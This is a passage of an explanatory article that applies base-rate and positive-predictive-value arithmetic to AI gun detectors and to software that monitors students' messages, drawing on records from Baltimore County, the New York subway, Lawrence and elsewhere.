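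Developers handle repeated images by grouping them. The detector in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) raised an alarm only after finding a pistol in five successive frames. It was tested on 30 scenes chosen because a person could see the guns clearly, and it still missed the pistols in three. Requiring several frames removes brief errors, such as a glint of light that looks like a barrel for a fraction of a second, but does little to prevent false alarms from an umbrella that looks like a rifle the whole time it is in view.

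The grouping also needs a consistent counting rule. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that protects industrial control systems, counts each continuous alarm as detecting at most one attack. Otherwise, one very long alarm could count as detecting every attack that happened while it was sounding. Schools could do the same with cameras by counting each continuous sighting of an object as one flag, whether real or false.

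The most useful measure for a school is the number of false flags per camera-day (one camera running for one school day). It matches the work reviewers have to do, and a district can multiply it by its number of cameras. Suppose the 40 schools in the example each have 50 cameras, for a total of 2,000 cameras and 360,000 camera-days a year. If each camera raises one false flag every 100 school days, the district will get 3,600 false flags a year, or 20 per school day. At the middle estimate from the previous section, a gun would come into view in a district of this size about twice in five years. With 90% sensitivity, roughly one flag in 10,000 would be real, or about one in 2,000 at the high estimate. These are flags before any review.

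A short demonstration cannot establish a low false-alarm rate per camera-day. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tested software that detects camera tampering and recorded no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video. By the rule of three, this shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.33 per camera-hour. At that rate, a school with 50 cameras could still get about 130 false alarms in an eight-hour day. To show that the rate is below one per 100 camera-days, a district would need 300 camera-days without a false alarm, or six school days with 50 cameras.

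Those six days should also include difficult conditions. One of the simpler methods in the tampering study produced no false alarms in 8.6 hours of ordinary outdoor video, but about 46 an hour when the footage included bad weather and shaking cameras. A summer trial in an empty building would miss the backpacks, umbrellas and band instruments that cause false alarms during the school year.

### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

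The closest formal precedent for these calculations comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging how likely an alarm is to be real without considering how rare the threat is.

Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 records in a million are signs of an intrusion, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Even if the software catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. But if the false alarm rate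 rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if the software catches every intrusion.

Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection systems are limited mainly by how well they suppress false alarms, rather than how well they recognize attacks. He compared published test results with his target for the false alarm rate. Several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, which would mean that between one alarm in 10 and one in 1,000 was real. A few came close to the target, but he was unsure that they would do as well outside the tests.

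Later work supports the general pattern. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes measurements from a security center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day, of which 0.01% were successful attacks. Another 27% were attempted attacks that failed, and 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason, much like a scanner correctly finding a police officer's pistol. As with knives in schools, PPV depends heavily on what counts as a threat. It is 0.01% if only successful attacks count and about 27% if failed attempts count too. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that it was still unclear in cybersecurity how low a "low" false alarm rate needs to be.

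The same arithmetic applies to entrance scanners. The base rate in the school example is half of Axelsson's, so his target of one false alarm in 100,000 would give the school a PPV of 47%. A scanner's false alarm rate of 5% is 5,000 times that target.

Axelsson's standard for an acceptable PPV is harder to apply to schools. He thought that if half of all alarms were false, the person responsible would soon learn to ignore them. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, and noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Investigating a possible computer break-in can also take hours and end without a clear answer, while a staff member can usually settle a scanner alarm by looking in a bag. People may tolerate many more false alarms when each one takes a minute to check.

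In another way, a school is a harder case than Axelsson's office. His security officer would see up to two real intrusions a day, while staff at a typical school in the example would find less than one gun a year among about 4,500 false alarms. They would have very few real alarms to keep them alert. Nikita Ermolaev of IPVM, a research firm that tests security equipment, told the Dallas Observer that operators pay too little attention to scanner alarms because so many are false. That is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but it fits the studies Axelsson relied on.

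The argument applies less neatly to cameras. Axelsson chose to treat ten log records as one event, and acknowledged that different detectors and attacks probably need different units. Choosing a unit is also a problem for video, which is another reason to use false flags per camera-day.

### When a low PPV is acceptable

Defenders of school scanners can reasonably object that many respected screening tests also have a low PPV. Mammography, the X-ray test for breast cancer, is the best-documented example. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) analyzed 458,175 screenings with the newer three-dimensional form of the test. Radiologists called for a closer look after 38,203 of these screenings, and 2,638 of those women had cancer. The PPV was 6.9%, so about 13 of every 14 alarms were false.

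People in the field don't treat this as a failure. The accepted range for PPV at this stage, set by expert opinion, is 3% to 8%. It has an upper limit presumably because a radiologist who followed up only the most obvious cases would have a high PPV but miss many cancers. *Performance Measures* (BCSC, 2026), from the same research group, reports that 57.6% of radiologists fell within the range in 2011 to 2021.

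Mammography is slightly worse than the example scanner at telling real cases from harmless ones. Its sensitivity was 87.4% and its false alarm rate 7.8%, giving a likelihood ratio of about 11, compared with 18 for the scanner. Mammography's PPV is still hundreds of times higher because cancer was present in about 1 screening in 150, while guns are present in 1 scan in 100,000. The false alarm rate also affects PPV. In the Netherlands, where radiologists recall fewer women, *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* reported a median recall rate of 4.9% at first screenings in 2010 and a median PPV of 13.3%.

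The low PPV is tolerable because doctors do more tests before treating anyone for cancer. A woman with a suspicious mammogram usually gets more images first. A doctor recommends a biopsy, which removes a small piece of tissue for testing, only if those images also look suspicious. By then, 32% of the remaining cases are cancer. About 35,600 screenings in the American study were false alarms, but only about 4,200 of them led to a biopsy. Some women without cancer still go through weeks of worry and a biopsy.

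Repeated screening adds to these harms. With a 7.8% false alarm rate, a woman screened every year for ten years would have about a 56% chance of at least one false alarm, if each result were independent of the others. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* examined repeated screening using almost 3 million mammograms from about 900,000 women. Students go through a scanner 180 times a year, so even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about one in six would set off at least one false alarm each year, again assuming independent results.

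Airports accept an even lower PPV. ProPublica found that body scanners gave false alarms between about a quarter and half of the time in several early trials, although Manchester Airport in England reported less than 5%. At the airport gun rate of 7.4 per million, a scanner that wrongly stopped 5% of passengers would produce about 6,800 false alarms for every gun, even if it caught every gun. A newer algorithm cut the false alarm rate by half, a TSA official told Congress, according to Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*, but the scanner in the school example would have to cut its rate by a factor of more than 5,000 for half its alarms to be real.

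An airport alarm usually leads to a targeted pat-down and sometimes a test for traces of explosives, according to Sherman's (2023) testimony for the federal Government Accountability Office, *TSA Could Better Ensure Detection and Assess the Potential for Discrimination*. TSA sets a maximum false alarm rate for each technology, but the figures are classified. Equipment can get worse after installation. When the Department of Homeland Security tested some explosives and liquid scanners already in airports in 2015 and 2016, several no longer met the detection requirements. A school that calculates PPV from its first month of results should therefore recalculate it later.

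So a low PPV is not enough reason to reject an entrance scanner. If staff respond to each alarm in the example with a calm one-minute bag search, 180,000 false alarms will take 3,000 staff hours a year. That is a considerable expense, and many students will find the searches annoying or humiliating, but a district could decide that finding 32 guns is worth it. The same PPV would be indefensible if each alarm brought armed officers or a lockdown. Before anyone takes a step that serious, a second check has to raise the probability that the alarm is real. How high that probability needs to be depends on the harm of a false alarm compared with the harm of a missed gun.

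The comparison with mammography also has a limit. Randomized trials have shown that mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer, so doctors can weigh a known benefit against the false alarms. A district that defends its scanners by comparing them to medical screening needs evidence that they prevent injuries or deaths, as well as a tolerable next step after an alarm.

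## What the records of weapons detectors in use show

Most of the false alarm rates in the calculations above were assumptions. Records from working systems can replace some of these assumptions, but only if they include both the number of alarms and the number that involved a real weapon, and few do. The most complete records come from school cameras in Baltimore County, Maryland, and from a month of scanning subway riders in New York.

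### Baltimore County's cameras

Baltimore County Public Schools started using Omnilert in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. In October 2025, police handcuffed a Kenwood High School student after the system flagged a bag of chips as a possible gun. The next month, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education released its findings on complaints that the system was "ineffective and inefficient," according to The Banner.

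According to the figures Matthews gives from the investigation, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. So out of every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

The 1% figure has better support than the 96%. The Banner also reports it and adds that staff had received thousands of alerts. Its article on the findings doesn't mention the 96%, and Newsweek's staff used an AI assistant to produce Matthews's article, so a district should check the 96% figure before relying on it.

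### Why this is not a 99% false positive rate

More than 99% of the alerts were false positives that required no police response, according to the Kenwood students' lawsuit, which cites the inspector general. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) describes the lawsuit, summarizing a Guardian report.

That wording does not separate whether the object was a gun from whether anyone needed to call the police. An alert can be correct and still not need police, for example if the camera has seen a school officer's pistol. Matthews notes that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Police can also respond when there is no gun, as they did on November 7, 2025, after an Omnilert alert at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. They found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions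 AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025). The 1% may not include the Kenwood alert, because safety staff had canceled it before the police came.

The 99% also differs from the false alarm rate defined earlier, which is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. The software examined images from thousands of cameras for two years and flagged very few of them, so its false alarm rate per image must be tiny, even if nearly every alert was wrong.

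However, the students' figure may be close to correct for unauthorized guns, the target that matters most to parents. If staff had seen a student with a working gun, they would presumably have called the police. Unless they wrongly canceled some real alerts, the PPV for unauthorized guns was no more than 1% among the alerts that reached the district, even after Omnilert's reviewers had removed most of the flags.

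A PPV that low is about what the base rate predicts. The county's monitoring budget is $5.09 per student, which implies about 110,000 students. By the three estimates given earlier, a gun would come into view of a camera in a district of that size about once, four times or 22 times in two years. "Thousands" of alerts probably means between 2,000 and 9,000. If the system caught 90% of the guns, between 0.01% and 1% of alerts would be real.

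The same range implies a workload of roughly 6 to 27 alerts per school per year. If those alerts were the 4% of flags left after filtering, the software raised between 50,000 and 225,000 flags in two years. The district has said the system is connected to more than 7,000 cameras, and the inspector general put the number at 9,500. Over 360 school days, that is one flag for every 11 to 68 camera-days. The camera example in the previous section assumed a somewhat lower rate of one for every 100. These are loose estimates, because the system did not cover every school at first and also raises flags in the evening.

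A few more counts would settle most of the dispute:

| Count | What the district could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Alerts sorted into unauthorized guns, authorized guns, replicas and harmless objects | PPV for each definition of a threat |
| Flags before review, with the number of camera-days | How often the software itself is wrong |
| Discarded flags that turn out, on a second look, to show a gun | How many real guns the reviewers threw out |
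| Guns that passed in view of a camera without a flag | Sensitivity |
| All police responses, including any that followed a canceled alert | How often a false alarm reaches students |

The first count should take little work if the district or Omnilert has kept the images, since sorting 9,000 alerts at one minute per image would take 150 hours. The students' lawyers also want districts to publish errors and outcomes, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.

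Other districts publish even less. According to SecurityInfoWatch, a security official in a neighboring district said that the same system had produced no false positives there as severe as the one at Kenwood. That is reassuring about how the district handles alerts, but it could be true even if the district had thousands of less severe false alerts.

### ZeroEyes' thousand guns

ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 fake and real guns. The number is plausible because the company has human reviewers and many customers. But it is only one of the four counts in an outcome table, and it combines real guns with fake ones.

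The figure does not separate real guns from fake ones, or replicas pointed at people from harmless toys. ZeroEyes also sells to customers other than schools, such as the transit agency for the Las Vegas area, which has installed the software in all of its transit centers. A school board can't tell from the figure how many of the guns were in schools, or how many were held by someone who meant harm.

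The larger gap is the lack of any count of false alerts or misses. Two very different products could both advertise 1,000 guns:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Guns found | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False alerts sent to customers | 250 | 20,000 |
| Guns in view but missed | 100 | 3,000 |
| PPV | 80% | 4.8% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 25% |

The share of ZeroEyes notifications that involved a gun can't be calculated from the company's count of 4,659 customer notifications in the first ten months of 2026, because its running total of 1,000 guns dates from before most of them. If ZeroEyes found another 1,000 guns in those ten months, and each notification concerned a different object, about 21% of the notifications would have involved a gun, real or fake. That would be far better than Baltimore County's record, but it is a guess that the company could easily replace with its own data.

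### The gun that Omnilert did not detect

In January 2025, Omnilert's system at Antioch High School in Nashville did not detect a 17-year-old student's pistol. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing one student and wounding another, and then shot himself.

Omnilert says the shooter did not brandish the gun in view of a camera running its software. The company has since recommended that schools turn the software on for all eligible cameras where feasible. According to SecurityInfoWatch, investigators also blamed the camera's position relative to the shooter, not a flaw in the model.

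In May 2026, a student who was injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. According to Matthews, the student alleges that Omnilert failed to adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and how visible the weapon is. The allegations remain unproven.

Omnilert's explanation and the student's complaint could both be right. If the gun never appeared in front of a camera that was running the software, the case is no evidence that the software recognizes guns poorly. But the district had bought protection for a school, and the system failed to provide it. The sensitivity that matters to a district is the product of two numbers:

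sensitivity of the whole system = share of guns that come into view of a covered camera × share of those that the software recognizes

Suppose 40% of the people who take out a gun in a school do so in view of a camera the software monitors, and the software recognizes 90% of the guns it could see. The system then detects 36% of the people who take out a gun. A vendor's test with a gun held up in front of a camera measures only the 90%. A district can raise the 40% by having the software monitor more cameras, but license costs and false flags then rise roughly in proportion to the number of cameras.

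Timing also limits what detectors can do. The industry says the process from first image to sending officers takes less than five seconds. But if the student kept his pistol hidden until he reached the cafeteria, even a perfect system would have raised the alarm only moments before the first shot, and the shooting was over 17 seconds later. To prevent it, the cameras would have needed to capture the gun much earlier. An alarm could still have helped police and medics arrive sooner.

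### Evolv scanners in the New York subway

The 2024 New York trial, described earlier, has the most complete counts of any scanner record discussed here: 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. If the false positives don't include the knives, the scanners sounded 130 times, or about once every 21 scans.

The PPV depends on what the police were looking for:

| Target | Real alarms out of 130 | PPV | Range compatible with the data |
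|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0 | 0% | 0% to about 2% |
| Any knife or gun | 12 | 9.2% | about 5% to 15% |
| Illegal weapons | somewhere from 0 to 12 | 0% to 9.2% | unknown, since police did not say whether the knives were legal |

The false alarm rate of 4.3% is the most reliable result, since its margin of error is less than one percentage point either way. At that rate, a high school with 1,000 students would get about 43 false alarms every morning. It would do more scans in three days than the whole trial included.

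Riders and students carry different things, so the rate in schools will not be exactly the same. Riders may carry fewer binders and band instruments. Schools may also set their machines differently.

The trial was far too small to test whether the scanners find guns. Finding no guns in 2,749 scans is compatible with as many as one in about 900 riders carrying a gun, or with almost none carrying one. If riders carried guns as rarely as students do in the middle estimate for schools, 1 in 200,000, police would have had to repeat the trial more than 70 times to expect a single gun. The counts also do not measure misses, because the reported figures do not include any search of the 2,619 people who did not set off the scanners.

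### What scanners find and flag in schools

School scanners do find guns. In January 2025, police arrested a student after an Evolv scanner led staff to a loaded gun in a backpack, Undark reports. Blad, citing the local television station WSMV, reports that Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old high school student on March 6, 2026, after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in the student's backpack. A school without scanners might not have found either gun.

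SecurityInfoWatch reports that AI systems had detected at least six guns in Nashville's schools by March 2026. It describes the equipment as similar to the camera software at Antioch and treats the finds as evidence that such software can work when cameras are well placed. But at least the March gun, which was in a backpack, must have been found by another type of detector, because a camera cannot see into a bag. Without knowing which product found which gun, a buyer cannot use the six finds as evidence for either type. There is also no published count of the systems' false alarms.

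Even poor scanners would often find guns. Evolv told Undark that its machines screen 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings, which makes about 153 million scans in a 180-day school year. About 80 guns would pass through the scanners each year at the low estimate of how often students carry them, and about 770 at the middle estimate. Machines that missed half of these would still find between about 40 and 380 a year, enough for regular news stories. At New York's false alarm rate, the same machines would wrongly stop about 36,000 people every school day.

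The drop in guns found in Charlotte-Mecklenburg and Atlanta is just as hard to interpret. The scanners may have led students to leave their guns at home, or they may be failing because students bring guns in without passing a scanner or carry them past one that does not react.

The Maryland Center for School Safety collected similar reports from the state's school systems. Seven of them said that detection equipment had made schools safer, and described a "huge deterrent effect" and "significant reductions in weapons". One said people now leave prohibited items in their cars. That is some evidence of deterrence, though a gun in the parking lot is still close to the school. The interim report gives no weapon counts from before and after, so readers can't check how large the reductions were.

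The best-documented causes of false alarms are ordinary school items such as notebooks, water bottles and laptops. Most students carry at least one of these every day, so the errors repeat. In New York, a false alarm was usually a one-time event for a rider, but a student whose binder sets off the detector may be searched every morning until someone works out the cause.

Charlotte-Mecklenburg has students hold their laptops overhead, which helps staff resolve these alarms quickly. But if staff get used to blaming the laptop, they may let through a student who has both a laptop and a gun. A box at the student's hip on Evolv's screen cannot come from a laptop held overhead, so the screen offers some protection, but only if someone looks at it each time.

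Camera software has less predictable triggers. Undark reports that critics cite a clarinet that one system mistook for a gun. At Kenwood, the inspector general found that the position and angle of the student's hand, and an object that stuck out slightly past the fingers, had set off the software. Such alarms are harder to prevent than those set off by laptops, which a school can ask students to take out, because a school can't ask students to stop holding things at their sides.

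Staff can also let a gun through when the sensor works. In April 2024, a student walked through the metal detectors at a Dallas high school and later that day shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed "human error". Equipment also breaks down. Two Maryland school systems said their AI scanners often needed repair, and one takes spare parts from machines that no longer work. A record of guns found and missed should therefore include the hours when each scanner was out of service, and should separate the guns the sensor missed from those staff let through after an alarm.

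### What researchers have tested

Researchers have mostly studied whether software can recognize a weapon in an image. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well scientifically, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. A 2024 Security Journal paper he co-wrote on the limits of visual weapons detection argues for combining several disciplines and emphasizes that there is little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented a shooting in a real setting such as a school.

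In the same year, a team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil submitted a systematic review to a research workshop. The team found that only 13 of about 10,500 papers on artificial intelligence, security and weapon identification dealt with computer vision algorithms in schools and other public spaces. It reported a lack of studies of specific educational environments and called for more empirical data. It also noted two persistent weaknesses, the high number of false positives and poor detection of small weapons such as knives. Poor detection of knives is a serious problem for schools, which confiscate knives far more often than guns.

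Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how effective commercial AI weapons detection is, in schools or anywhere else. Newer versions of the algorithms produce fewer false positives, but a school cannot estimate its number of alarms from this general improvement.

Benchmarks can't supply that number either, because weapons can be far more common in their images than in a school, as in the 2026 test discussed earlier. They are more useful for comparing one model with another. Their sensitivity figures can also be unreliable. The 2017 handgun detector raised an alarm in 27 of 30 scenes, or 90%, but with so few scenes the true figure could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. All 30 scenes showed guns that a person could see clearly, so none of them tested the software on a dark hallway or a pistol half hidden by a sleeve.

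Field evidence is scarce largely because guns are rare. At the middle estimate, a gun comes into view of a camera once every five years in a district with 10,000 students. To observe 30 real cases, researchers would need to follow 150 such districts for a year and find some other way to learn about the guns the software missed. Sensitivity is therefore much easier to measure with staged tests. False alarms are easy to study in the field because any school with a detector has them every week.

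Evidence about injuries and violence is weaker still. The Maryland Center for School Safety concluded in December 2025 that no definitive research indicates that these systems reduce incidents. It cites a 2011 review of 15 years of research on metal detectors in schools, which found no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimization, although some studies reported that fewer students brought weapons. That research covered older detectors, which are better at finding metal than at telling a gun from a laptop, so the results may not apply fully to the new scanners. State law required the center to publish a final report by December 1, 2026, and the center planned to gather formal evaluations before then of how well the technologies work and whether they are biased.

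## Software that looks for threats in students' messages

Staff can resolve most scanner flags by opening the bag. Flags on students' messages are harder to resolve because two careful readers can disagree about what a student meant, and later events often don't show which reader was right.

### How a sentence becomes an alert

The software first collects text, including text a student never sent. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle searched students' accounts, devices and online activity, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026). In Marana, Arizona, it picked up words a student had typed on a school laptop and deleted within seconds, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Family sues Marana school district over never-sent email*.

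The simplest way to screen text is with a keyword list. A list that includes "kill" will flag a threat that uses the word, but also an essay about *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A statistical model scores the whole passage instead. Its developers train it on examples people have labeled dangerous or harmless, so it can give the book title a low score. But the model has only the text, and whether a remark between friends is a joke may depend on something one of them said at lunch.

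Gaggle's employees review the flags, decide which ones to pass on and sort them by severity. A worrying essay might lead to an email that a counselor reads the next morning. If a student seems to be in immediate danger, the company phones the school's emergency contacts. If nobody answers, it may ask police to check on the student. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that such systems can also notify police and school officials immediately.

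The response can come within minutes. At a West Palm Beach school testing Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. A student journalist who interviewed the teacher told Lurye that "they were taken away like five minutes later".

### What the alerts in Lawrence were about

Vendors rarely release their error rates, so most of what outsiders know comes from districts that keep their own records. The best example is Lawrence, which started using Gaggle in November 2023. The Associated Press obtained the district's data through a public records request and found that Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from student homework.

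That is about seven alerts per school day, of which two or three seemed to need attention. Homework caused roughly a quarter of the false alarms. In one photography class, the software deleted students' pictures as suspected nudity, and the principal's office called the students in. Their backup copies showed no nudity. Another student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

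One useful alert in three is an excellent result by the standards of weapons detectors. In Baltimore County, fewer than one camera alert in 100 called for notifying the police. But the Lawrence figure depends on the judgment of the officials who received the alerts. They may have dismissed a student who was in trouble, or counted a trivial case as a concern. The data also do not cover students whom the software missed.

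Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025. They allege that it violates their First and Fourth Amendment rights by conducting "drag-net searches and seizures" of students' work without suspicion. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025), the complaint says that administrators made one student describe every image in her art portfolio. It also says that Gaggle often intercepted students' requests for help before they reached a teacher, counselor or parent.

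The district stopped using Gaggle that fall and switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote. The district says it needs this kind of software to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). The Lawrence Times (2026) reported that when student journalists asked for records about the switch, the district delayed for months and wanted $13,000 to produce them. A federal judge found that the district had broken the state's open records law in bad faith, and in July 2026 ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal costs.

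No court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself was legal. A jury trial is scheduled for January 4, 2027.

### Arrests and suspensions over jokes

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school account. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her parents say in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let them speak to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

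Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". His defense is partly fair, because the software found a sentence about killing people, as the district bought it to do, and adults chose to arrest the student. But a company that sells alerts to schools in a state with such a law can expect some alerts to lead to arrests.

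The Marana case shows how little text can trigger an alert. A high school student was at home drafting an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school if the grade didn't improve, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned in less than an hour. Dunn (2026) reports in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* that the school suspended the boy, although he had a spotless record and his mother explained the joke. The family sued, and the case was still undecided in September 2026. Dunn thinks the student has a strong case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that schools have only limited authority over what students say off campus.

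Social media companies also monitor messages. In Florida, Snapchat's software detected a girl's joke about school shootings in a private story. The company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

### Why one alert can be both right and wrong

To calculate PPV, a district has to decide what counts as a real alarm. That definition matters more for message monitoring than for any scanner, because vendors sell the same alerts as a way to find both students who need help and students who plan to attack.

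Far more students need help than plan an attack. In the CDC's 2023 survey, about one high school student in five said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. The 21 or so attack plots that become public each year amount to about one for every 2.4 million students. The table below assumes one planner per 100,000 students a year, which allows for more than 20 hidden plots for each known one. It applies that rate to a district with 10,000 students, about the size of Lawrence, and treats the ten months of data as one school year.

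| What counts as a real alert | Share of alerts that are real | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A concern that staff did not dismiss | about 1 in 3 | School officials' judgments in the Associated Press analysis |
| An imminent threat of suicide or violence | about 1 in 24 | Officials spoke of "dozens"; this assumes 50 in the ten months |
| A planned attack on the school | about 1 in 12,000 | One planner every ten years, whom the software always catches |

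A message such as "I want everyone here to die" could come from a desperately unhappy student who would never hurt anyone. An alert for that message is correct if the school responds by calling in a counselor rather than the police. A vendor can truthfully say that a third of its alerts are useful, but a principal who concludes that a third of flagged students are dangerous will overestimate the number who are dangerous by a factor of thousands.

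### Attacks that never come

Acting on an alert about a planned attack may prevent the attack, which makes it hard to tell whether the alert was correct. A gun in a backpack, by contrast, is there whether or not anyone acts on the alarm. Suppose staff speak to 100 students after alerts about violence, and none of the students attacks anyone. The school may have prevented an attack, or there may never have been one to prevent, and its records would look the same in both cases. If the district counted an alert as correct only when an attack followed, software that helped prevent every attack would have a PPV of zero.

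Suicide researchers faced this problem long ago. The psychiatrist George Murphy wrote, "Prevention, however, generates no data", and argued that any method of predicting who will die by suicide will produce many false positives.

The base rate can still help in judging claims of prevented attacks. If only one student in 100,000 plans an attack, a district with 10,000 students that claims to have prevented five in a year is almost certainly counting students who would never have attacked. Preparation is easier to verify than intent. Investigators can find out whether a student tried to get a weapon, wrote a plan or chose a date, so a district can count the alerts that uncovered such evidence. That count would leave out students who had planned an attack only in their heads.

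### Meehl and Rosen on predicting rare behavior

Psychologists worked out the consequences of low base rates long before schools could buy software that looks for threats. Albert Rosen published a paper in 1954 on the difficulty of detecting suicidal patients, and he and Paul Meehl generalized the argument the next year. *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) is about psychological tests that sort patients into groups.

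Meehl and Rosen argued that a test should lead to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. This standard is hard to meet when a condition is rare, because a psychologist who says that nobody has it will nearly always be right, as will a threat detector that never raises an alarm. They complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test did better than assuming that nobody had the condition.

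The condition for a rare behavior follows in three steps:

1. Saying "no" to everyone produces one error for each person who has the condition.
2. Using the test corrects some of those errors (the real alarms) but adds new ones (the false alarms).
3. The test therefore reduces the total number of errors only if real alarms outnumber false ones, meaning sensitivity × base rate > false alarm rate × (1 − base rate).

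In other words, PPV has to be above 50%. For planned attacks, with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, the software could wrongly flag no more than about nine students per million each year. If each of Lawrence's 1,200 alerts concerned a different student, and the district had treated every alert as a prediction of an attack, it would have wrongly accused about 12% of its students, which is more than 13,000 times that limit.

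The alerts fail the test even if any genuine concern counts as a correct alert. Believing all 1,200 would have been wrong about 800 times, compared with about 400 for ignoring them all.

Few people would say the district should have ignored the alerts. The rule counts every error equally, but missing a suicidal student is far worse than having two unnecessary conversations. As with scanners, an alert with a low PPV can justify a closer look but not a conclusion about the student.

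*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen also saw psychologists confuse two figures: the share of patients with a condition who show a sign, and the share of people showing the sign who have the condition. Statistics about school attackers can lead to the same mistake. In 77% of school attacks, at least one other person knew of the plan, according to *Threat Identification and Assessment Programs in Schools*, a summary from the gun safety group Everytown. That is a good reason to take reports from students seriously, but it does not mean that 77% of students who talk about an attack will carry one out, and the true share must be tiny.

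### The case for monitoring as suicide prevention

The vendors' best argument is about preventing suicide. Many more students are at risk of suicide than of carrying out a shooting, so a much larger share of alerts can be real. A student may type something at midnight that they have told nobody, and a school can respond by calling a parent instead of with a search or an arrest. Amy Bennett, chief of staff at Lightspeed, told Lurye that the software helps understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive". Educators say it has saved lives, and Lawrence officials credit it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

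Researchers have failed to predict which people will die by suicide, even with far better information than a school has. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* followed 4,800 people admitted to a veterans' hospital and tried many measures, alone and in combination. Each attempt missed many suicides and flagged too many other patients to be workable. Vendors can fairly reply that they don't need to predict deaths. Murphy, too, thought clinicians should focus on detecting risk. A student who is thinking about suicide needs help even if they would have survived without it.

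In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Of these, 72, or about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalization under a state law for people who may harm themselves or others. This is some evidence that alerts can concern serious cases. But a hospitalization shows only that officials thought a student was in danger, and the alert itself may have influenced them. It doesn't show that the student benefited, and Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember examinations under this law as traumatic.

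The two districts' figures are not comparable, either. Polk, which has more than 100,000 students, recorded a little over one alert per 1,000 students a year, while Lawrence recorded about 120 per 1,000. Polk's officers may have received only the most urgent alerts. A buyer who sees a hospitalization rate or a false alarm rate should ask which alerts the vendor included.

Finding out whether monitoring prevents suicides would take a very large study. Roughly one American of high school age in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. If the software prevented a fifth of these deaths, researchers would need about 3.5 million student-years with the software and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suicide attempts are far more common, so a study that counted attempts treated in hospital could be much smaller.

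Such a study would also have to look for harm. Ray and Boitey (2026) report in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* that students say surveillance in school makes them less willing to talk to adults about their mental health or a friend in crisis. If students stop writing about their troubles on school accounts, the software will find fewer of those troubles, and the drop in alerts could look like an improvement. Monitoring also creates files that can leak. Reporters investigating one district's software accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (The Seattle Times and Associated Press).

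### Behavioral threat assessment

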